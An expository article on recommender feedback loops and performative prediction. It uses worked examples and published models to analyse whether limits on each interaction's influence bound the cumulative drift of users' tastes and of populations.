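# Recommender feedback loops and performative prediction: do limits on each interaction bound the drift of a population?

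## What is a recommender feedback loop, and what would a limit on each interaction restrict?

A recommender is software that chooses which songs, videos, articles or products to show a person, using predictions learned from past behaviour. Music services, online shops and social networks regularly retrain their recommenders by fitting a new model to more recent behaviour, which earlier recommendations have already influenced. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices determine the training data and the recommender's output influences their later choices.

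People usually worry that these loops change users slowly. One song rarely alters anyone's taste by much, but a service may recommend thousands of songs to the same person. An obvious safeguard is to limit how much each interaction may change a person. Whether that would also limit how far a whole population moves depends on which quantity the limit restricts, and two are easy to confuse. One is how much a person changes in a single interaction. The other comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory about predictions that influence the thing they predict.

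### One listener, one round

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the recommender feedback loop into three stages. For Ana, a hypothetical user of a music streaming service, these are collection (the service records her behaviour as data), learning (it trains a model on the data) and serving (it shows her the model's results).

A round can start with the prediction, which the service makes with a scoring function. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) writes this function as s(u, i, c), the expected value of recommending item i to user u in context c, which might include the time of day or the device. Because most platforms collect few explicit ratings, they estimate the function from implicit feedback such as purchases, searches and the time a person spends on an item. The service then puts the highest-scoring songs in Ana's playlist.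 She plays some, skips others, and finds some music on her own.

Her taste may change as she listens. In the mere exposure effect, people come to like a thing because they have met it before. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for this effect in the logs of 125,000 users of a large streaming service, each of whom met at least one newly released song 40 times within two months. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest. Interest rose over the first exposures, peaked at about the twelfth and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most users presumably knew already, it only declined. The rise for new songs was small. The coefficients of the fitted curve imply that the chance of a play of at least 30 seconds increased by less than one percentage point. The sample also consists largely of fans, and the logs do not separate songs that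 the service recommended from songs that people sought out. Still, the curve is a reason not to assume that every repetition changes interest in the same direction.

Ana's plays and skips then enter the log, and the operator retrains the recommender. In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, this happens at the end of each "epoch", a block of simulated days. Between retrainings, a simulated user picks from the recommended list with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise picks from a personal set of popular, familiar and unknown items. They ran the simulation on listening records from the music site Last.fm and on Amazon purchases, with several kinds of recommender. When they held adoption fixed and followed a run through time, each person's consumption became less diverse under every recommender they tried. Comparing only the end states of different runs could give the opposite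 impression, that higher adoption made each person's consumption more diverse.

### A changed record and a changed listener

None of this yet shows that Ana's taste has changed, because her record can change even if her taste doesn't. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two cases. In an individual feedback loop, the recommender's decision changes the person, as when a run of news articles shifts a reader's political opinion. In a feature feedback loop, the decision changes only the observed characteristics that the model uses. The paper's example is viewing time, which depends on what the service chose to show, whether or not the person's interests have changed.

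In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues produced an almost pure case of the second kind. They took about a million film ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and simulated 20 rounds of recommending, choosing and retraining. In each round, a simulated user was more likely to choose films higher in the list, and the chosen film was added to that user's profile. Under all three algorithms, the mix of genres in the profiles moved further from its starting point as the rounds went on. The simulated users had no underlying tastes that could change. Mansoury and colleagues note that the drift was in the system's representation of preferences, and that the output of a recommender relying on this representation may stop matching what people actually like.

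Studies with real listeners have the same difficulty. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), Spotify users explored an unfamiliar genre over six weeks. Their most-played tracks ended up slightly closer to that genre, by 0.034 on a scale built from audio features such as energy and danceability. But the researchers had asked them to listen to playlists from the genre, and those plays could have put tracks on the most-played list. Liang and Willemsen also say they cannot tell whether their tool or something outside the study caused the change.

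Asking people about their attitudes measures taste more directly than counting their clicks. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, gave 110 people short daily mixes of electronic music for four weeks of a twelve-week study and asked about their attitudes before, during and after. The share who were fairly open to the genre rose from 73% to 86% in the group with more diverse mixes and from 76% to 82% in the other group. Both groups heard electronic music, so the study cannot show how attitudes would have changed without recommendations.

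A limit meant to protect people has to restrict changes in their tastes. A limit on changes in the log could forbid harmless changes in what a service happens to observe, and it could miss a real change in taste that doesn't show up in plays and skips.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the loop its standard mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. The paper replaced it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results when an operator deploys the model with parameters θ. For example, if θ sets how strongly a service favours new releases, D(θ) describes what its users play under that setting.

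A small example, adapted from one of theirs, illustrates the remaining definitions. Suppose a service has two groups of listeners, and X is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The model predicts that a listener will play a certain song with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The 0.2X term is a difference in taste that exists regardless of the prediction. The 0.2θX term is the performative part. A more confident prediction moves the song up or down the playlist, which affects whether people play it. With θ = 0, 70% of the first group play the song.

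The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its deployment produces, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ). In the example, the loss ℓ is the squared difference between the prediction and what the listener did.

Repeated risk minimization is an idealised form of retraining. In each round, the operator finds the model with the lowest loss on the data produced under the previous model, and deploys it. In the example, starting from θ = 0, the models are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25.

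At 0.25, retraining no longer changes the model. It predicts that 75% of the first group will play the song, and 75% do. Such a model is performatively stable, meaning that it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, compare stable points to echo chambers because the resulting data never contradict the model.

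A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. In the example it is θ = ⅓, which predicts 83% for the first group when only 77% play the song. The forecast is worse calibrated, but its average loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it has pushed the two groups further apart, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering loss steering, and contrast it with learning, which takes current conditions as given. Optimality is also harder to confirm than stability. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an operator can check stability by retraining on the current model's own data, but confirming an optimum means comparing every possible model on the data that each would produce.

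The theory uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two populations are. If each population's distribution is thought of as a heap of earth, this is the least average distance the earth must be carried to turn one heap into the other. For example, if a tenth of listeners move by 0.5 on a scale of taste and nobody else moves, the distributions before and after are at most 0.05 apart.

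### Two limits that are easy to confuse

A step cap, δ, limits how far one interaction may move one person's taste. If x is Ana's taste before she hears a recommended song and x′ is her taste afterwards, the cap requires |x′ − x| ≤ δ. The same limit applies to every listener and every interaction.

Sensitivity, ε, restricts how much the population's response may change when the operator changes the model. In the definition that Perdomo and colleagues use, a distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

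W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the models' parameters. In the example of the two groups ε is 0.2, so raising θ by 0.1 shifts the chance of a play by two percentage points. A step cap compares one person at two moments. Sensitivity compares the populations that would exist under two different models, and neither of these has to resemble the population before the service arrived.

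A system can therefore satisfy either limit while breaking the other. Suppose taste runs from 0 (acoustic) to 1 (electronic), every listener starts at 0.50 and has one interaction per round, and the cap is 0.01.

In the first example, a service's autoplay function follows every song with an electronic track, whatever the value of θ. After one session every listener is at 0.80. The outcome is the same under all models, so the sensitivity is zero, even though each listener has moved by 0.30, which is thirty times the cap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe ε = 0 as the static, non-performative case. That is right for retraining, since a new model never changes the data, but it doesn't account for how far the listeners moved.

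Now suppose a service's listeners settle at 0.495 if θ is at least ½ and at 0.505 if θ is below ½. Nobody moves by more than 0.01, so the cap holds. But models at 0.499 and 0.501 lead to populations 0.01 apart, which is five times the difference between the models. For models at 0.4999 and 0.5001 the ratio is fifty, and it grows without bound as the models get closer, so no finite ε is large enough. This is a scaled-down version of a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues in which retraining never settles. An operator who retrained this service's model to predict the listeners' position would also alternate between 0.495 and 0.505 forever, though the listeners would barely move.

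Another reason not to read sensitivity as a limit on what happens to individuals is that the Wasserstein distance depends only on the overall distribution, and people can trade places within it. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) analysed a model in which each user is assigned one randomly drawn recommendation and receives it repeatedly. When the recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' initial opinions, and users have no lasting pull towards their own starting point, everyone ends up at the opinion recommended to them. The distribution of opinions ends exactly where it began, so a survey of the population would show no change, even though a typical individual has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations.

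The closest published measure to the step cap is performative power, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as the largest average change in participants' data that a firm could cause by any action from a given set. It measures each participant's change separately before averaging, so two people who swap positions both count as having changed. But the average can hide a large change in a few people. If an action moves one listener in a hundred by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone, the average change is 0.005, which is under a limit of 0.01, even though that one listener moved by fifty times the limit. And if the data consist of clicks, performative power measures a change in behaviour, which may not reflect a change in taste.

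### Why a local limit appeals

The step cap and sensitivity are both local limits, because each concerns a single interaction or a single change of model. They are attractive mostly because a regulator or an engineer can specify one without deciding what a country's musical or political tastes should be in ten years, or forecasting what they will be.

A local limit can also be tested in short experiments, where an investigator changes what some users see and compares them with users who saw no change. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the measured effect of any one such action gives a lower bound on performative power. They describe a randomised experiment in which a browser extension altered the position of search results to measure the effect on clicks. A measured effect above the limit would show a breach, but a smaller one would not prove compliance, because another action might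 have a larger effect. It is harder to say whether outsiders could check a limit on changes in taste itself.

Neither limit restricts the number of interactions, though, or whether their effects point in the same direction. In the basic theory, the environment also has no memory and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives music platforms as a counterexample, because listeners' behaviour depends on the entire history of models, not only on the latest recommendations.

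People who worry about recommenders presumably care about cumulative drift, which is the distance between where a population is after many rounds and some stated baseline. The baseline might be the population's starting state or the course its tastes would have taken without the recommender. The choice matters because tastes change for many other reasons. The question is whether a small δ or a small ε bounds that distance and, if not, what further condition would.

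## How far can many small influences carry a person or a population?

If each interaction can move a person's opinion by at most δ, how far the opinion moves over many interactions depends on whether the steps point the same way and whether their effect wears off. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, δ is 0.001, and a person has 1,000 interactions. Depending on these two conditions, the person could cross the entire scale or typically end up less than 0.01 from where they started.

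### Steps that add up, cancel or fade

If every step has the maximum size δ and goes in the same direction, T steps move a person a distance of Tδ. In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, the whole scale. No other pattern of steps can move anyone further, so Tδ is an upper limit, but it grows with every interaction.

If each step is equally likely to go up or down, whatever the earlier steps were, the average displacement is zero, but individual people still move away from where they started. The square of a person's total displacement is the sum of the squares of the T steps, which is Tδ², plus the products of all pairs of different steps. Two steps are as likely to go in the same direction as in opposite directions, so the products average out to zero and the mean squared displacement is Tδ². Its square root, δ√T, is a typical displacement, about 0.03 in the example.

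That figure assumes that steps up and down are equally likely. If 55% of the steps go up and 45% go down, the average person moves up by 0.1, which is three times the random movement. Systematic movement grows in proportion to T, while random movement grows only in proportion to √T, so even a slight imbalance eventually moves people further than chance does. After 1,000 interactions, a split of 51.6% to 48.4% is enough to make the two equal.

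People may also drift back. Let d be a person's displacement from their anchor, the opinion to which they would return if left alone. If they lose a share κ of that displacement each round, then

d(next) = (1 − κ)d + step, where |step| ≤ δ.

The pull back toward the anchor grows with displacement, while the largest push stays the same. At d = δ/κ, the pull is κ × δ/κ = δ, which cancels a full step. Someone who starts at their anchor therefore never gets beyond δ/κ, even if every step points the same way. With δ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.1, and 69 full steps in the same direction take the person halfway there. If the steps are random instead, the typical displacement levels off at about δ/√(2κ).

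With δ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, the displacements are as follows.

| Steps | Long-run formula | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | Tδ | 0.10 | 1.00 | end of the scale |
| Random | about δ√T | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All in one direction, with return | at most δ/κ | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random, with return | about δ/√(2κ) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

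Lanzetti and colleagues derived limits of this kind for a standard model of opinion change. In each round, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion (weight α), their present opinion (weight β) and the recommendation (the remaining weight). In one simulation, α was 0.1 and β was 0.7, which left 0.2 for the recommendation. With these weights, a user who gets the same recommendation every time eventually settles 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or two thirds, of the way from their starting opinion to the recommendation. The weight on the starting opinion keeps the user from moving all the way. If α is zero, the user ends up at the recommendation, however small its weight in each round.

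In the same model, repeating a recommendation to a user widens the spread of opinions more than varying it does. If each user keeps receiving one randomly drawn recommendation, the recommendations contribute a spread of opinions equal to 0.67 times the recommendations' standard deviation. If the service draws a new one every round, the contribution is 0.28 times that standard deviation, although each recommendation has the same weight.

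### How small would the cap have to be?

An operator can promise that nobody will ever drift further than D from their anchor only if δ is at most κD. For D = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the largest permissible step is 0.0005. If κ is 0.001, it is 0.00005. If people don't return toward their anchor at all, no cap above zero can keep the promise over unlimited interactions. For a limited number of interactions, the cap would have to be D divided by that number. The long-run limit on drift under a cap of 0.001 therefore can't be calculated until someone has measured κ.

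The return rate per interaction also depends on how much people use the service, because they presumably return at some rate per day rather than per song. Suppose a listener loses a tenth of any displacement each day. With ten interactions a day, κ is about 0.01 and the ceiling is about 0.1. With a hundred a day, κ is about 0.001 and the ceiling is close to the whole scale, even though the cap and the listener's psychology are the same.

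Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled users who protect themselves by clicking less. These users drift back towards their original opinion whenever they ignore a recommendation. A user who always clicks ends up somewhere between that opinion and the recommendation, while one who clicks less and less, and finally stops, returns to the original opinion. This result is encouraging only if real people also drift back. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh did not measure whether they do, but assumed it based on psychological work on how people return to a baseline after temporary changes.

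The anchor might also move. Suppose it shifts a thousandth of the way towards the person's present opinion in each round. With δ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, the distance between person and anchor stays below 0.1, but 10,000 aligned interactions move the person from one end of the scale almost to the other. The formula δ/κ limits drift from the starting state only if the anchor stays fixed.

### Why retraining tends to align the steps

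Suppose Ana plays 52% of the electronic songs a service offers her and 48% of the acoustic ones. If the recommender always picks the song with the highest score, it will offer her only electronic music once it has enough data to detect the difference. A four-percentage-point difference in her behaviour has then become a hundred-point difference in what she hears. If listening moves her taste towards what she hears, the next batch of data will show a stronger preference for electronic music, and the retrained model will again offer her only that, without anyone having intended it.

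Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed such a loop mathematically. Their recommender treats tastes as fixed, but each recommendation draws the user's taste towards the recommended item. Even random recommendations change tastes, moving every user to the average of the catalogue. If the recommender nearly always picks the item with the best predicted response, it repeats one type of item until the user prefers that type to all others. The user's sensitivity to each recommendation falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of interactions so far, but the drift continues because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit. Even if a cap on each interaction's influence tightened at this rate, a person's taste could still drift any distance.

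Real recommenders sometimes try other items, so perfect alignment is an extreme case. A model from physics illustrates the cases between perfect alignment and pure chance. Schütz and Trimper's *Elephants can always remember* describes a random walker that remembers all its earlier steps. At each step it picks one of them at random, with equal probability, and repeats it with probability p or does the opposite. Up to p = ¾, the typical distance after T steps grows at most slightly faster than √T. Above ¾, it grows as T to the power 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, a thousand steps of 0.001 typically carry the walker about 0.34, eleven times as far as independent steps would. This number is an illustration, not a forecast, because the walker repeats or reverses past steps regardless of their results, whereas a recommender selects what worked.

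Retraining only on recent data might limit drift, but it would not remove the effects older recommendations have already had on listeners. *Tampered Memory Elephant Random Walk on One-Dimensional Integer Lattice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that walkers with a finite memory never enter the faster regime. If the walker with p = 0.9 remembers only its latest step, its typical distance after 1,000 steps is about 0.09. But if older recommendations have changed Ana's taste, her plays from last week reflect them, even after the service has deleted the older logs.

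Boredom makes successive recommendations less likely to push a listener in the same direction. Sguerra and colleagues found that interest in new songs declined after about a dozen exposures, and a model that learned this would stop repeating the song. But it might well recommend another from the same genre, which would still push the listener the same way.

### The comparison with privacy budgets

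Researchers in differential privacy have already had to work out how many small effects add up. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. An analysis has a privacy loss of at most λ if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^λ. (The usual symbol is ε, which would invite confusion with sensitivity.)

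Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, illustrates the problem with the example of an employer who sees a regularly updated count of staff receiving prenatal care. A single count reveals little about anyone. But if the count rises on the day a woman joins the company, the employer can compare it with the previous count and infer that she is pregnant.

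Results known as composition theorems limit the total. For k independent analyses, each with a loss of at most λ, the total loss is at most kλ, the counterpart of Tδ. Reaching that worst case takes bad luck. In an example with noisy counts, Steinke shows that all k random noise terms would have to fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2^−k. Anyone willing to ignore outcomes with a small probability q can use a lower limit,

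λ√(2k ln(1/q)) + kλ²/2.

For 1,000 analyses with λ = 0.001 and q = 0.000001, this gives about 0.17 instead of 1. When λ is small, the total grows roughly in proportion to √k over a wide range of k, as the total of random steps does.

A regulator of recommenders couldn't assume that total drift grows only with the square root of the number of interactions. Privacy loss in differential privacy can be bounded at roughly that rate because the operator adds fresh random noise to every answer. A recommender's influence has no such noise built in, and learning tends to make successive influences push in the same direction.

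The analogy also fails over time. A person's displacement can fade, which is where the ceiling δ/κ comes from, but nobody can take back an answer that others have seen. The closest parallel to this fading involves results that the operator never publishes. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the privacy loss of the final model stops growing after a certain number of small, noisy training steps. The model's parameters must stay within a bounded region, and the loss function must be convex, so that it has no separate valleys where training could settle. Later steps then obscure the effects of earlier ones. Bounds that allow for the release of every intermediate version keep growing with the number of steps.

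Apple's early use of differential privacy limited the privacy loss from each contribution but not the total over time. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the software and found that it capped the loss at 1 or 2 for each item of data sent to the company. But it allowed up to 16 per day across four applications and renewed that allowance daily, so the permitted loss over a year was 5,840.

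### Individuals and the population

If no person moves by more than a given amount, the population moves by at most that amount in Wasserstein distance, because moving each person to their new position is one way of turning the old distribution into the new one.

Suppose 10,000 listeners all start at 0.5, and each takes 300 steps of 0.001. If all the steps go up, the average rises to 0.8. If half the listeners always move up and half always move down, the population splits into one group at 0.8 and another at 0.2, while the average stays at 0.5.

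Independent random steps are harder to notice in a population. If the opinions of 10,000 listeners start with a standard deviation of 0.2, a thousand such steps move a typical listener by 0.03, but they raise the standard deviation to only 0.2025 and typically move the average by 0.0003. If each step instead has a 51% chance of going up, the average rises by about 0.02. That rise would be clear in the average over all 10,000 people but not in any one listener's history, where the random movement is larger.

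Individuals can even shift less while the population shifts more. Suppose the users in the bell-shaped example from Lanzetti and colleagues move only halfway to the opinion recommended to them. The typical individual shift halves to 0.71 standard deviations, but the population's standard deviation falls by 29%, whereas it stays the same when users move all the way. A survey would therefore show a change only when users move halfway. In simulations where the recommender kept trying new items, Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar pattern among users with little attachment to their starting opinion, with the largest individual shifts accompanying the smallest population shifts. The pattern weakened and eventually disappeared as that attachment grew.

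The average return rate can also be misleading. Suppose half the listeners have a return rate of κ = 0.05 and the other half have κ = 0.002. With δ = 0.001, their ceilings are 0.02 and 0.5. An operator who measured only the average return rate, 0.026, would calculate a ceiling of about 0.04 for everyone, but half the listeners could move more than ten times that far.

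## How do recommenders shift preferences in mathematical models of users?

The calculations so far assumed the direction of each step. Models of users derive that direction from a rule for how a person responds to a recommendation. Under three influential rules, a recommender can move someone from mild interest to an extreme even though each exposure has very little effect. Other rules are at least as plausible and give different results.

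### Interest in one item at a time

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave each user a separate level of interest, μ, in every item. It is positive for things the user likes and negative for things the user dislikes. Each time the recommender shows the item, interest changes by a partly random amount:

μ(next) = μ + f(μ, ξ),

where ξ is random noise. In their simulations, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises interest by δ, and a failure to click lowers it by δ.

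They call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In the weak form, it eventually reaches any given distance but may come back, as a fair random walk does. In the strong form, it eventually stays beyond any given distance. Their theorem on strong degeneracy requires that interest can always move outwards, that beyond some level the average step points outwards by at least a fixed amount, and that no step exceeds a fixed size. They therefore assume a limit on each interaction when they prove that drift is unlimited.

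For an item with δ = 0.01 and an initial interest of 1, the user initially has a 73% chance of clicking. No single exposure changes that probability by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Clicks are more common than refusals, so interest tends to rise, which makes clicks even more common. The probability takes about 450 exposures on average to reach 99%.

The theorems don't cover a user who drifts back to an anchor, because beyond the distance δ/κ every step moves the user back towards it. Jiang and colleagues also solve a version without noise, μ(next) = (1 + k)μ + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, which equals the same bound, δ/κ, when k = −κ and b = δ.

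In the main simulation, five recommenders each chose five items out of 100 in every round, for 5,000 rounds. All except random selection soon narrowed their choice to the five items that reinforced themselves most. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew each item's δ, then under one that knew the user's current interests, then under two learning algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items. Large errors in the recommender's knowledge of the user slowed the drift, but small errors sped it up because the recommender happened to pick items that reinforced themselves faster.

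Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item in this simulation moves to an extreme, but their theorem supports this only for items with a positive δ, where a click raises interest. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowered interest. High interest in such an item leads to clicks, which bring interest back down, so this simple form of boredom is enough to keep it from moving to an extreme.

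As a remedy, they favour a growing catalogue combined with continual random exploration. With a fixed catalogue, the recommender must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the operator can limit how often anyone sees each item. Over 10,000 simulated rounds, proportional growth stopped the drift under random selection and both learning algorithms, but not under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge.

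This remedy depends on the assumption that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. A music service that adds electronic songs every day can play a listener nothing but electronic music without repeating a song.

### Interests that carry over between items

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They studied matrix factorization, a common technique that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. For films, the numbers might stand for genre, length and language. An item's score is s = u·x, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the user's list u and the item's list x. The predicted probability that the user will like the item is 1/(1 + e^−s), and items with higher scores are more likely to be recommended. After each round, the recommender adjusts u to fit the user's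 reactions, so a reaction to one film also changes the scores of similar films.

The central assumption is that the user's true preference is always slightly more extreme than the prediction. The gap depends on the score and the user's susceptibility, g, a number between 0 and 1. For a song with a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it. With g = 0.2, the lowest value simulated, the user likes such songs 69% of the time. Once the recommender learns this and predicts 69%, the user likes them 75% of the time. The gap is smaller when an opinion is already firm, but it never reaches zero.

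Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items' features vary in every dimension, the only equilibrium is a user who is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the length of u grows in every round. This holds for any g above zero and any learning rate. If the features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero in every round. So g limits the gap between user and prediction at each moment, but the two can move together without limit. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open the question of how fast this happens.

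Simulations of the process used either 100,000 artificial items or film and song ratings from real users. In both cases, the predicted probabilities moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. In another simulation, a small part of the catalogue represented problematic content that the simulated users were inclined to like. Its share of recommendations kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of the items. Harmless items with similar features led users towards it.

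Removing most of the problematic items therefore did not stop the process. Making the recommender's updates smaller and smaller helped more, because u grew more slowly and recommendations stayed more varied. But the theorem holds for any learning rate, so smaller updates delay the amplification without reversing it. In a three-week test on Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues instead cut the scores of borderline videos by 90% for users who had seen many of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, but the test did not measure their tastes.

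### A taste that turns towards what it meets

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste and an item as arrows of length one, p and q. The user's affinity for the item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When the user consumes the item, taste becomes

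p + a(p·q)q,

rescaled to length one. The fraction a sets the strength of the influence. If the user likes the item, p·q is positive and taste turns towards the item. If the user dislikes it, taste turns away. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Each exposure multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + a and leaves the part at right angles unchanged. The tangent of the angle between them is the second part divided by the first, so each exposure divides the tangent by 1 + a. (The formula in the paper's first proposition has the exponent −t where the proof gives −2t. The proof is correct, and agrees with this rule.)

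In one example, a = 0.01 and a listener's taste is 80 degrees from a style of music, which means she likes it only slightly. The service recommends that style every time.

| Exposures | Angle between taste and item | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80° | 0.17 |
| 100 | 64° | 0.43 |
| 250 | 25° | 0.90 |
| 500 | 2° | 1.00 |

The first exposure turns her taste by a tenth of a degree, and no exposure turns it by more than 0.3 degrees, so a cap of 0.3 degrees per interaction would permit the entire shift. The tangent shrinks towards zero for any a above zero, so a smaller a only slows the shift. As in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, the angle could still approach zero even if each recommendation affected her less than the last. For example, if a starts at 0.01 and falls in proportion to 1/(t + 100), where t is the number of exposures so far, the angle is 43 degrees after 500 exposures and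 3 degrees after 10,000.

The same recommendations can also drive similar people apart. Two listeners at 89 and 91 degrees from an item have almost the same taste, but the first likes it very slightly and the second dislikes it as slightly. With a = 0.01, after 1,000 exposures the first is less than a fifth of a degree from the item, and the second is equally close to its opposite.

This makes it easy for the operator to please users. Dean and Morgenstern prove that always recommending one item the user likes even slightly loses only a fixed total of affinity compared with recommending perfect matches, however long the process lasts. The user's taste comes to fit the item, so high ratings are poor evidence that a service has discovered what people wanted. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes also converge on the nearest item, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern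 call mode collapse.

They propose a different aim: keeping the user's taste p close to where it started. Repeating the closest available item fails, because taste still turns towards it. A random mixture of items can work if the starting taste is the direction that the mixture reinforces most. For an equal mixture of two items, this requires both to be close enough to the starting taste. If they lie 30 degrees to either side of it and the service plays each half the time, the strength of reinforcement is cos² 30° = 0.75 along the starting taste and sin² 30° = 0.25 across it, so the taste stays near the middle. If the items lie 60 degrees to either side, the strengths are 0.25 along the starting taste and 0.75 across it. A user who began by liking both items equally then ends up 30 degrees from one and 150 degrees from the other, liking the first and disliking the second.

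The guarantee also requires the influence a to decline over time, or the taste will keep moving. The recommender must also know the starting taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the recommender can infer it from ratings, although collecting the ratings already changes the taste.

### Boredom, adaptation and surprise

Each of these results follows from a feedback loop in which liking something leads to liking it more. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that modellers should begin from effects that psychologists have documented, and they turn three of these into update rules. Under mere exposure, taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the person encounters, whether or not they like it. Under hedonic adaptation, in which pleasure or displeasure wears off, taste moves a fixed fraction of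 the way back to a baseline, regardless of the recommendation. Under operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen behaviour, taste moves towards items that were better than expected and away from items that were worse.

The last rule produces cycles of something like boredom. A recommender finds something the person enjoys and repeats it, and the person's interest rises. Their expectations rise too, until the item is no longer better than expected. A slight disappointment then lowers interest, which leads to a larger disappointment, and interest falls almost to zero before the cycle begins again with something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and treat them as a prediction to test.

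If a recommender repeats one item indefinitely, the rules lead to very different places.

| Assumed response | Where repetition leads |
|---|---|
| Clicks raise interest, refusals lower it (Jiang and colleagues) | to one extreme or the other |
| Taste turns towards liked items and away from disliked ones (Dean and Morgenstern) | to the item or its exact opposite |
| Mere exposure | to the item, even if the person disliked it at first |
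| Mere exposure with adaptation | part of the way to the item |
| Operant conditioning | interest rises and collapses repeatedly |
| Adaptation alone | back to the baseline |

Curmei and colleagues prove that under any mixture of their three rules, a user's taste stays within a range set by its starting point, its baseline, the available items and the opposites of those items. They criticise Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest, which no real person has. The criticism is fair, but a bounded taste can still move a long way, since the available items may lie far from where it started. Jiang and colleagues note that their results also hold on a scale with two ends, where degeneration means getting arbitrarily close to an end.

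A second criticism applies to the matrix factorization model of Kalimeris and colleagues, in which the user's true preference depends directly on the recommender's estimate. Changing the stored estimate alone would therefore change the user's taste. Curmei and colleagues doubt that this captures how recommendations cause preferences to change. The steady growth of u depends on the assumption that preference follows directly from the estimate, because this growth requires the user's true preference to exceed every prediction.

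The claim that interests grow without end depends on self-reinforcement. The claim that repetition can move a person's preferences all the way to an item requires only mere exposure with no opposing effect. Neither claim holds if boredom or adaptation is strong. Curmei and colleagues report laboratory evidence for effects in both directions. In one study, each extra exposure to a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, liking for a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. These experiments covered short periods, and Curmei and colleagues did not test their rules on data from a working recommender.

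Varied consumption doesn't show which process is changing people's preferences. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. Under mere exposure, it achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard method. It did so by repeatedly shifting the user's taste across the catalogue, yet an auditor who checked only engagement and diversity would have preferred it.

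### Influence between users

People also take opinions from one another, and a recommender affects whom they hear from. The Friedkin–Johnsen model averages opinions much as the model of Lanzetti and colleagues does, but with a person's neighbours in place of the recommender. Each person i has a fixed innate opinion s_i and an expressed opinion z_i, which changes in each round to

z_i(next) = (s_i + Σ w_ij z_j) / (1 + d_i),

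where w_ij is the strength of the tie between i and j, and d_i is the total strength of i's ties. Expressed opinions settle down over time. If ties work equally in both directions, their average then equals the average innate opinion, whatever the network looks like. Rearranging the ties can't move the average, but it can change how far apart people are.

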